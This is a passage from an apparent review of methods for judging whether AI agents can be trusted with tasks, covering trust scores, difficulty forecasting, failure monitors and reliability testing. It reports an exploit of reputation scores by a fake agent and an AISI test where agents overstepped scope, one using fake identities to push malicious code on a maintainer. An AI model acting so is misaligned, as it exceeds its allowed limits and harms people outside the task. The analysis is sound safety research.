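A company choosing between current agents should probably use the overall score unless one agent's advantage in a skill holds up on new tasks.

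### Agents with no record in a skill

Xia and Wang's formula has a serious flaw when an agent has never attempted the target skill. Suppose the agent has attempted B tasks in one related skill and succeeded at a share o of them. With no direct results, its score is

βBo / (βB) = o

Both β and B cancel, so the agent gets its whole score from the related skill, however weak the link between the two skills and however few tasks it has done. If a third agent, C, has made one successful payment and never split a bill, it scores 1.00 for bill splitting. With β = 0.1, C ranks above both A and B.

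Xia and Wang show how someone could exploit this. They added an incompetent agent to the AppWorld pool, with a perfect record on notes and none on phone tasks. With β = 0.1, the system gave it the phone tasks, and regret rose from 0 to 0.94. One successful notes task was enough. (Splitting the record among several false identities worked just as well.)

Several obvious defences failed. Limiting the number of notes tasks did not help, because one is enough. Capping the borrowed evidence did not help either. Honest agents' results on notes and phone tasks had a correlation of 0.86, so the adaptive version also borrowed heavily between them and was no safer.

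The defence that worked was to require direct evidence, so that an agent couldn't borrow successes from other tasks until it had attempted at least one phone task. This cut the attack's effect to zero. An attacker can still get round the rule by attempting one phone task and failing it, but it then needed 64 successful notes tasks to win the phone work again. After two or more failures, it didn't succeed with up to 64 notes successes. However, the formula depends only on the ratio of borrowed successes to direct failures, so 128 would be enough to offset two failures.

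The rule disadvantages honest newcomers more than the test could show, because all 14 agents in the AppWorld logs had attempted every app. An agent with 200 successful notes tasks and no phone record gets no credit towards phone tasks, although its notes record is good evidence if the skills are closely related. If relying parties choose only agents with a phone score, this agent can never earn one unless someone gives it trial tasks.

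A gentler remedy is to add the Beta score's imaginary success and failure to the discounted counts. With β = 0.1, agent C then scores (0.1 + 1)/(0.1 + 2) = 0.52 for bill splitting, behind A at 0.63 and B at 0.70. C could still raise its score by making hundreds of payments, so this works best with a limit on borrowed evidence. If borrowed evidence counts as at most two tasks in total, an agent with no direct record can't score above 3/4, so it will always rank below an agent that has completed 18 of 20 bill-splitting tasks. Xia and Wang didn't test this combination.

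### How general competence is

Borrowing makes sense only if an agent that is good at one skill tends to be good at others. Researchers study this with factor analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying quantities that could explain why scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together.

A single factor explains much of the variation in language models' benchmark scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks, four of which tested paid work or tool use. The leading factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks shared. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Both papers used scores from the same company, Artificial Analysis, so their results are not fully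 independent.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half the variation in the leading factor. Removing the effect of date lowered the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the size of the drop is very uncertain. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that the dominant factor in an older set of scores largely reflected model size. The skills of agents released in the same month are therefore probably less closely related than these correlations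 suggest.

Benchmark scores also show some specialisation. Zhu predicted scores on each of the four benchmarks of paid work and tool use from scores on the other eleven. A single average explained 77% of the variation and several factors explained 81%, but the single average did better with another family of prediction methods. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second component, of borderline significance, that distinguishes models that do well on agentic tasks but worse on vision and mathematics. A model's mathematics score may therefore be a poor guide to how well it works as an agent.

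Even a strong correlation leaves large errors for individual agents. Suppose agents' success rates in one skill have a standard deviation of 0.15 and a correlation of 0.79 with their success rates in another. The typical error in predicting the first rate from the second is 0.15 × √(1 − 0.79²), or about 0.09. If the threshold for delegating a task is 0.85, an agent with a predicted rate of 0.90 would be given the task but could easily have a true rate of 0.81.

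### Whether good conduct is general

The evidence on conduct is thinner and contradictory. Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, tested 24 models in 904 scenarios designed to tempt them into 37 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and resisting correction. One component explained 60.2% of the variance, and models that behaved well in one respect usually behaved well in others. The only exception was self-preservation, on which models that behaved well otherwise tended to do slightly worse.

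This is the best evidence for a general quality of good conduct, but Petrova and Burden acknowledge that the result may be unstable because they tested fewer models than behaviours. A single model, Claude Opus 4.5, also judged every scenario, so if it favours a certain style of answer, that would push all 37 scores in the same direction. Its scores agreed well with people's on a sample of 50 scenarios, but it and the human raters seldom identified the same faults.

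In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. They could better predict how closely two benchmarks agreed from whether both used a model as the judge than from whether both claimed to measure the same thing. Rankings on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks agreed closely, but benchmarks that claimed to measure the same aspect of safety often disagreed.

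Other studies find several separate qualities. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and found that one factor explained only 47% of the variance in 134 models' estimated abilities and fitted the data poorly. Three factors explained 77%: strictness in refusing harmful requests, truthfulness, and handling requests whose harm depends on context. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated (correlation 0.01). *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) also found that several dimensions predicted held-out responses on safety benchmarks far better than one did.

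Some kinds of good conduct even conflict. Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found the same. Averaging an agent's scores for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones would hide whether it is well behaved or merely unhelpful.

Researchers also disagree about whether capability predicts behaviour. Petrova and Burden's general factor correlated at 0.72 with a capability index across 19 models. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models with access to tools would use dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safety. The models' risk scores also varied by domain and were higher in cybersecurity and self-proliferation.

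Most of this research tests chat models on harmful requests or difficult conversations. None of these studies measures whether an agent that respects its permissions in email will also respect them in payments, which is what a relying party would most like to know. Until one does, a score for conduct in one area should give very little weight to evidence from others, because an agent that refuses to help build a weapon may still issue a refund without authorisation.

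## Predicting success on tasks the agent has not attempted

An overall trust score gives every new task the same chance of success, so it can't help a company decide which tasks to assign to the agent. Separate scores for each skill help only a little, because tasks that need the same skill can vary widely in difficulty. For example, fixing a bug in a payment system can take anything from a one-line change to a redesign.

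To rank one agent's tasks by risk, a forecaster needs information about each task. This information can come from other agents' attempts, the task's description, or the time a person would need to do it.

### Ability minus difficulty

Item response theory is a method that psychologists developed for analysing exams. It gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, β. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of success is the logistic function of the difference:

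p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

When ability equals difficulty, p is 0.5. An agent with an ability of 1 has a 1/(1 + e^(−2)) = 0.88 chance of completing a task with a difficulty of −1, but only a 1/(1 + e) = 0.27 chance if the difficulty is 2.

The same formula in terms of odds is ln(p/(1 − p)) = θ − β, which fits neatly with Coleman's version of the delegation rule, p/(1 − p) > L/B. Combining the two gives a limit on difficulty. Delegate when

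β < θ − ln(L/B)

With B = 1 and L = 3, the agent with an ability of 1 should be assigned every task with a difficulty below −0.10. With L = 19, the limit drops to −1.94.

To fit the model, researchers take a table of which agents solved which tasks and find the abilities and difficulties that make those results most probable. If an agent has attempted only half the tasks, they can still estimate its ability and use the formula to predict its results on the other half. The predictions depend only on the difference between ability (θ) and difficulty (β), so the scale has no natural zero, and researchers often set the average ability to 0.

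Like an overall score, the simple version ranks agents in the same order for every task. It also cannot estimate the difficulty of a task that no agent has attempted, and most of a company's own tasks are of this kind.

### Estimating difficulty from the task itself

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) estimates the difficulty of unattempted coding tasks from their contents. It uses public results from four benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, the harder SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0, and GSO, in which agents must make software run faster.

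They estimated the agents' abilities and the tasks' difficulties from the results, then trained a linear formula to predict each difficulty from a numerical description of the task. The description included an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a text, and ratings by language models, for example of how much specialised knowledge the task requires. For a new task, the difficulty β comes from the formula and the agent's ability θ comes from its past results.

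Ge and colleagues also split an agent's ability into one part for the model and one for the scaffold, and added them together. In their data, Claude Opus 4.6 has an ability of 3.33 and the Claude Code scaffold one of −0.71, which makes 2.62 for the pair. A task of average difficulty on SWE-bench Pro (0.41) then has a predicted success rate of 0.90, and one on GSO (2.91) has 0.43. The data contained no results for Claude Code on either benchmark. (These averages are a little too low, because they leave out tasks that no agent solved.)

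The researchers tested their predictions by holding out different parts of the data. The table shows the AUC of each prediction, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Ranges cover several benchmarks.

| Held out | Their AUC | Comparison AUC | What the comparison uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual results | 0.81–0.94 | 0.81–0.94 | Standard item response theory |
| Tasks | 0.76–0.84 | 0.66–0.73 | The agent's average success rate |
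| Agents | 0.92–0.93 | 0.84–0.85 | The task's average success rate |
| Benchmarks | 0.67–0.72 | 0.57–0.64 | The model's average success rate elsewhere |

The first row has no simple baseline for comparison. It shows that splitting ability into two parts barely reduces predictive performance, by at most 0.005 on any benchmark. The "new" agents in the third row were only new pairings of models and scaffolds that the data already included in other pairings. The method can't predict anything for a model that has no results.

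The two middle rows also suggest that knowing which tasks are hard helps more than knowing which agents are good. On SWE-bench Verified, a forecast based only on each agent's average had an AUC of 0.72, while one based only on each task's average had 0.85. These figures come from different held-out data, so the comparison is rough.

A relying party would probably predict less accurately than the second row suggests, because those predictions used the tests that grade the task and a reference solution, which a party that needs the agent wouldn't usually have. When Ge and colleagues used only the problem statement, the AUC was 0.79 on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, 0.72 on SWE-bench Pro, and 0.71 on GSO, where it was no better than predicting from the agent's average success rate. Letting a model inspect the project's existing code, which a company could do, raised these figures by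 0.02 at most.

A more practical use of the method is to shorten tests of a new combination of model and scaffold. Adding their two known abilities gives a first estimate, which in a trial on 30 combinations was off by 0.79 on average, enough to move the forecast for a task with a true 50% chance of success to 69% or 31%. Each test task then corrects the estimate, and the most informative tasks are those the agent has an even chance of solving. Without the first estimate, tests needed about 10 randomly chosen tasks to become as accurate. By about 40 tasks, the starting estimate no longer mattered. Ge and colleagues warn that simple addition may stop working as developers train more models together with their own scaffolds.

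### How a useless forecast gets a good AUC

These AUCs pool the results of many agents, so a forecast can score well just by ranking strong agents above weak ones. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) assembled results for 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, attempted by 497 agent configurations. When they gave every task the same difficulty, the forecast still had an AUC of 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUC to 0.806. Neither forecast can help someone who has already chosen an agent rank tasks from the same benchmark, because both give those tasks the same difficulty.

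Krsteski and Meyer therefore used a rank correlation to compare the predicted and measured order of difficulty within each benchmark. A value of 1 means the two orders match perfectly, and 0 means there is no relationship between them.

| Prediction based on | New tasks from familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding | 0.107 | 0.017 |
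| A small model's uncertainty | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| Everything combined | 0.399 | 0.225 |

For the third row, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its reasoning about each task. A small open model then read that reasoning, and the researchers measured how uncertain the small model was about each next word. The combined version used five such small models, along with the embedding and facts about the task and benchmark.

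The combined predictions are clearly better than chance, but the drop on unseen benchmarks is serious because a company's own work is usually more like an unseen benchmark than a familiar one. In a separate comparison of statistical methods, the best one for unseen benchmarks put two tasks in the right order about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Its rank correlation averaged 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.23 across benchmarks, so it was probably close to zero on some of them.

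Measured difficulty can also reflect faults in a benchmark. Krsteski and Meyer describe a SWE-bench Verified task that looked average but that agents solved only 9% of the time. An audit by OpenAI had found that the task's description left out necessary information. Agents solved another task 72% of the time, more often than predicted, and the audit had listed it as one that models had probably seen in training. Two examples don't show how common such faults are, but they show that the predictions of a model trained on benchmark results may reflect flaws that a company's own tasks don't have.

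### A profile of what the task demands

Part of the trouble may be that a single difficulty score can't show why a task is hard. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) replaces that score with a profile of 18 demands. Eleven are cognitive capabilities, such as logical reasoning, and five are branches of knowledge. A language model uses written rubrics to rate each demand from 0 to 5 or more.

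The last two demands, volume and unfamiliarity, make a task harder without requiring more ability. A model that gets 95% of simple sums right will get ten out of ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). Unfamiliarity matters because a model may solve a famous puzzle from memory but fail an unfamiliar one of the same kind.

Each model gets an ability score on each of the same scales, based on how its success rate falls as that demand rises. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The profile predicts failure because the second demand is well above the second ability, even though a comparison of the model's average ability (2.25) with the task's average demand (1.25) would suggest success.

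The researchers rated the demand levels of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks and collected answers from 15 language models. They then trained predictors to estimate from these levels whether a model would answer a question correctly. The predictors did better than ones based on embeddings or a fine-tuned language model, which are tougher baselines than an average success rate. Their advantage was largest on tasks and benchmarks outside the training data. This fits Krsteski and Meyer's finding that embeddings carried over badly to unseen benchmarks, and suggests that named demands carry over better than a general representation of the text.

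However, Zhou and colleagues tested models on answering questions. An agent that works for an hour with tools can also fail because a website changes or because it loses track of what it has done, and none of the 18 scales was designed for such failures. The models they tested, such as OpenAI's o1, are also old now.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

A time horizon uses a measure of difficulty that a relying party can estimate without any AI results, which is how long the task would take a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it by timing people on software tasks and finding the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the calculation fits a logistic curve for each model to the logarithm of human time. If t is the human time in minutes, the curve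 is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

This model is item response theory with each task's difficulty fixed in advance by t, the time a human takes to complete it. Every doubling of t lowers the log-odds of success by b, and the 50% horizon is the value of t at which the log-odds reach zero. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives 80% horizons, which are much shorter.

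Two horizons are enough to recover the whole curve. As an illustration, take Claude Opus 4.5's horizons on the original set of tasks, which were 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) for 50% and 27 minutes for 80%. An 80% chance is odds of 4 to 1, and ln 4 is 1.386. The two lengths are log₂(289/27) = 3.42 doublings apart, so

b = 1.386/3.42 = 0.405

A two-hour task is log₂(289/120) = 1.27 doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. The log-odds of success are then 0.405 × 1.27 = 0.51, or a success rate of about 63%.

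The curve also converts a delegation threshold into a maximum task length. At a threshold of 0.75, this model would qualify for tasks that take a person up to about 44 minutes. At 0.95, the limit would be just under 2 minutes, even though the 50% horizon is almost five hours. These figures are too unreliable to use as actual limits, because they depend on the curve's exact shape far from its midpoint, and there is good evidence that the shape is wrong.

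That evidence comes from *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models. The paper estimated the relationship between difficulty and human completion time from the data, rather than assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount each time human time doubles. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. The estimated relationship also predicted held-out results better than the straight-line one.

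On the curve for Claude Opus 4.5, the success rate falls from 94% on a 3-minute task to 79% on a 30-minute one. If those tasks are about equally hard for AI, at least one figure must be wrong. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is also much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The set of tasks is also becoming too easy for the best models. METR (2026) doubled the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or longer, but only to 31 of 228. METR (2026) later reported that its results increasingly depended on choices in the analysis, and that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. How testers count cheating can change the results even more, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. The times recorded for humans are also uncertain, because METR had no valid measurements for 29% of tasks and used an expert's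 estimate instead.

Even a perfectly fitted curve would give the same probability of success to every two-hour task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that some spatial reasoning is easy for people but hard for AI, while AI can quickly do other work that would take people an extremely long time. Krsteski and Meyer found a rank correlation of only 0.42 between fitted difficulty and human time. METR's tasks all involve software and can be scored automatically, so they are a weak guide to how an agent would handle a two-hour negotiation.

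*BRIDGE* (2026) works in the opposite direction, using models' results to estimate how long a task would take a person. This could save benchmark designers from having to time people. It doesn't help a relying party with an untried task, because there are no results to start from.

### Predicting a new model from its neighbours

The methods described so far need some results for the model being assessed. In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) estimate the success rate of a model that has never attempted the tasks. They started with 500 recorded runs by two other models in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. They then gave the new model each recorded situation and measured the probability it assigned to the action that was taken next.

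They then subtract the model's own average to remove its general level of confidence. The result is a profile, over 10,388 steps, of which actions the model is relatively likely to take in which situations. Models with similar profiles are close together on the map, and one way to predict a new model's success rate is to use the rates of its nearest neighbours.

Fujikawa and colleagues tested this with 100 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, all run in the same scaffold. They held out one model at a time and predicted its success rate on 50 tasks from the results of the other 99. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual success rates. All the maps use the ALFWorld recordings, including those in the last three rows.

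| Environment of the 50 tasks | Model size alone | Nearest neighbours | Linear formula | Linear formula with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| TextWorld (text games) | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| MiniWoB++ (simple web pages) | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

The 0.88 in ALFWorld is impressive for a model given only other models' runs. The typical error was 9 percentage points, partly due to chance, because a success rate measured on 50 tasks has a standard error of up to 7 points. But the nearest-neighbour method, which was the best in ALFWorld, was by far the worst on the web pages of MiniWoB++, where parameter count alone was a much better predictor. Adding model size to the linear formula avoids the worst of this problem. The resulting formula had a correlation of 0.81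 with average success in the three other environments, compared with 0.72 for size alone.

Models close together on the map also tend to act alike. In ALFWorld, their action sequences were more alike than those of models with the same success rate. The map was less useful for predicting which tasks a model would solve, since models of similar size or from the same developer's family were at least as alike in the tasks they solved. It therefore forecasts a model's overall success rate but doesn't help rank that model's tasks by risk.

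The method also needs the probability that a model assigns to a given text. Many commercial services don't provide this, so the study covers only open-weight models.

### Task difficulty and failing runs

Some monitoring tools try to predict failure while an agent is still working. If they were accurate, a relying party could stop failing runs early or focus its checks on the runs most likely to go wrong. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) wrote that developers of such tools often report AUCs between 0.85 and 0.94, but suspected that much of this accuracy came from the tools recognising hard tasks.

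The paper's example uses two tasks from the Django software project, which the same agent attempted ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor uses no information from the runs and gives every attempt at the first task a 10% chance of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% chance. The 10 successes and 10 failures across both tasks form 100 success-failure pairs. The predictor orders 81 pairs correctly and 1 wrongly, and ties the other 18, so its AUC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within either task, every attempt has the same forecast, so the AUC is 0.5.

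In this example, 18% of the pairs compare two attempts at the same task. In large collections of runs, fewer than 0.07% do, so an AUC calculated over all runs hardly depends on whether the predictor can tell a failed attempt from a successful one at the same task. The table shows the researchers' results for about 80,000 runs by three coding models. The last column compares only attempts at the same task by the same model.

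| What the predictor uses | AUC, all runs | AUC, same task and model |
|---|---|---|
| The task's past failure rate only | 0.945 | 0.500 |
| First 2 turns of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |

Existing tools had the same weakness. EarlyEval, for example, reached an AUC of up to 0.72 before the agent had taken any action, when its predictions could only have reflected the task itself. Among runs of the same task, its AUC was exactly 0.5 (chance level) at that point and between 0.45 and 0.52 during the first five steps. The researchers also looked for signs of failure in the internal states of two open models and found very little early in a run.

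Failures are easier to recognise later in a run and in weaker models. In a collection of runs by 17 models, the within-task AUC for recognising failures was 0.83 for the weakest model but 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest, no better than chance. This suggests that the best current agents will be hard to monitor, although the models also differed in ways other than strength.

In the same collection, the same model's other attempts at a task predicted the outcome of a run far better than the run itself did. Forecasts based on those attempts had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better), compared with 0.211 for forecasts based on the complete current run. Forecasts that used both also scored 0.103. Predicting the average failure rate for every run would have scored about 0.24.

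Forecasts of difficulty are still useful for deciding what to delegate. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs with a fixed limit on how much text the model could process. A system that chose tasks by how much text they required and how often another model had solved them completed 162 tasks, compared with 53 for one that took the tasks in turn. The researchers gave the first system each task's average text use in advance, so a real system would do somewhat worse. In a similar test with the other model, stopping runs that looked likely to fail brought no improvement. Stopping them would help only if the AUC within tasks reached about 0.84 to 0.93, while early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55.

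The study can't rule out a weak early signal, and it relies mostly on coding tasks and replayed runs. Even so, if an agent succeeds on 60% of its attempts at some kind of task, a forecast of difficulty gives every attempt the same risk, so it can't help a reviewer pick out the 40% that failed.

### New tasks, new benchmarks and new agents

How well a prediction works depends on what is new. Ge and colleagues' results allow a direct comparison because they also calculated the AUC of a model that had already been given the held-out results, which provides a rough ceiling. The middle column shows how much of the gap between the simple baseline and that ceiling their predictions closed. Where the task was new, these predictions used all their task features.

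| What is new | Share of the possible gain, coding agents | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A task from a familiar benchmark | 30–54% | Rank correlation of 0.40, against 0.09 for length (Krsteski and Meyer) |
| A whole benchmark | 30% | Rank correlation of 0.23, against 0.10 for length (Krsteski and Meyer) |
| A combination of a familiar model and scaffold | 80–88% | None |
| A model | Not possible | Correlation of 0.88, against 0.63 for size, in one environment (Fujikawa and colleagues) |

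The shares in the first two rows are similar, but the baseline is lower for a new benchmark, so the final AUC can still differ. On SWE-bench Pro, it was 0.76 when other tasks from the benchmark were available for training and 0.67 when none were.

Predictions for new agents look much more accurate than predictions for new tasks, but mainly because other agents have already attempted the tasks. A company can gain the same advantage by recording results for each task as well as for each agent. Hard tasks tend to stay hard when the model changes. In Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' study, the success rates of the two open models on 500 coding tasks had a correlation of 0.86. A record of the tasks the last agent failed is therefore a good starting point for predicting where the next one will fail, provided the new tasks resemble the old ones.

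All the success forecasts in these studies concern only competence. Ge and colleagues, Krsteski and Meyer, and METR predict whether an agent will complete a task, and Zhou and colleagues predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. The failure monitors use the same pass-or-fail grades. Fujikawa and colleagues come closest to measuring conduct, because their map compares the actions that models choose, but they didn't test whether neighbours on the map break the same rules. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied item response theory to safety benchmarks, but to models' answers, not agents' actions. A task with a predicted success rate of 0.88 could therefore carry almost any risk that the agent sends an unapproved email.

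## Rare serious failures, new versions and changed conditions

The failures that harm a relying party most, such as deleting a customer database, are usually rare enough that an agent's record contains none. The relying party then has to judge the risk from a series of tasks without such failures, which is much weaker evidence than it looks.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent causes a serious failure on a share f of its tasks. If the tasks are independent, the chance that it completes n of them without a serious failure is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound on f is the value at which this chance is 5%, because an agent with a higher failure rate would produce such a clean record less than one time in twenty. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is approximately

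f = 3/n

A record of 300 clean tasks therefore supports a failure rate of at most 1%, and supporting a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tasks. An agent that fails on average once in every 1,000 tasks has a 74% chance of completing 300 without a failure, so 300 clean tasks hardly distinguish it from an agent that never fails.

After n clean tasks, the Beta score puts the chance that the next one is clean at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If it is clean, the chance for the one after that is (n + 2)/(n + 3), and so on. Multiplying these chances for the next m tasks cancels nearly everything and leaves

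(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

When m = n, this is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), so the agent has only about an even chance of repeating its clean record, however long that record is.

| Clean tasks so far | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that the next 1,000 are clean |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 23% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 75% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 97% |

A risk-neutral relying party needs only the expected failure rate, which is 1/(n + 2) after n clean tasks. If a serious failure costs 10,000 times what a success earns, the party needs about 10,000 clean tasks instead of 30,000. A company that delegates 20 tasks a day would still take 500 days to complete that many.

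### Testing for very low failure rates

Engineers faced this problem in aircraft and nuclear reactor software long before AI agents existed. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) derived the same result for continuous operation. If a system has run for t hours without failing and the observer has no other evidence, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is one half.

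Critical systems on civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. An observer without prior beliefs would have to watch a system run for a billion hours without failure to give it an even chance of lasting another billion. Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that, if the probability of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, testers would wait over a million years on average for a single copy of the system to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

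Agents are an easier case, because most relying parties would accept a much higher failure rate and a developer can run thousands of copies. With 1,000 copies, 30,000 one-hour tasks take 30 hours. But someone has to check every run for serious failures, which takes 5,000 hours at ten minutes a run. A model can do the checking, but it will miss some failures. If it catches 80% of them, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8n).

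Developers also fix failures as they find them, but further gains in reliability take increasing amounts of testing, so extrapolating from early improvement can mislead. Littlewood and Strigini give data from the testing of a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total test time grew nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first, and the remaining faults rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. When developers test an agent by provoking misconduct, they probably also find and fix the common kinds first and leave the rare ones.

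### Evidence from outside the record

Besides an agent's record, a relying party may know how its developers built it and what limits the surrounding software enforces. Littlewood and Strigini accept such evidence in principle but show that extreme claims require a lot of it. In their example, an observer sees a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure and wants to conclude that it has a 50% chance of running a million hours without one. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at 46% before the test began, so the test added very little.

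For less extreme claims, prior evidence can save a lot of testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial statement of belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a target, ε. Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer. When no failures have been observed, that prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at ε and the other 10% just above p, the highest failure rate the assessor would accept. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) stresses that such a prior is a cautious reading of the assessor's beliefs, not the beliefs themselves.

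If θ is the prior confidence in the target, the confidence that the failure rate is below p after n clean tasks is

θ(1 − ε)^n / (θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n)

Zhao and colleagues applied this to self-driving cars. A standard statistical test needs 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that the cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

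The table applies the formula to an agent claimed to cause a serious failure on fewer than 1 task in 1,000. The target is 1 in 10,000.

| Prior confidence that the agent meets the target | Clean tasks needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |
| None stated (3/n rule) | 3,000 |

Justifying the 90% is the hard part. If a developer's last four agents all met the target, a uniform prior gives a 5/6 chance that the next one will, which would reduce the requirement to about 1,480 clean tasks. But showing that the earlier agents met a target of 1 in 10,000 would have taken about 30,000 clean tasks for each one. The argument also assumes that the new agent resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

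Simple controls around the model can provide better evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing prior confidence on safety systems, such as one that brings a car to a stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. The equivalent for an agent would be a payment service that refuses any payment over £100. Its designers can test that limit without predicting how the model will behave.

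Conservative inference requires much more evidence once failures occur. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, with 43 recorded deaths, an assessor with 90% prior confidence needs 79 billion miles of driving to support a claim that would pass a standard test after 5 billion.

### Nineteen unsanctioned actions

All these figures are valid only if the trials are independent and neither the agent nor its mix of tasks changes. A July 2026 test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how easily such assumptions fail.

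UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent went outside the scope of the test and acted on the live internet, with 19 such actions in total. Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no real-world harm.

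The table combines these figures with the number of Mythos 5 runs affected, which comes from XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 |

If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally likely to overstep, and the runs were independent, GPT-5.6 Sol would account for at most one of the ten runs only about 2% of the time, so the difference between them is probably real. The other five models didn't overstep in any of their 44 runs, but that suggests only that their overall rate is below about 7%. A model with nine of those runs, roughly the average, could have a rate as high as 28%.

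The conditions were also unusually permissive. UK AISI allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The instructions named the networks that agents could attack and several systems that were out of bounds but, as OpenAI notes, did not explain how agents could use the open internet. The public cannot buy these configurations, and UK AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. The 21% is therefore not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would misbehave in ordinary work such as sorting a company's invoices.

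The incident clearly shows the difference between competence and conduct. UK AISI concludes that the agent took these actions to solve its assigned task. If the attack on the open-source project had led it to the protected data, a test that checked only for the data would have recorded a success. On a hard task, persistence can raise both an agent's success rate and its rate of serious breaches.

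### Runs that depend on one another

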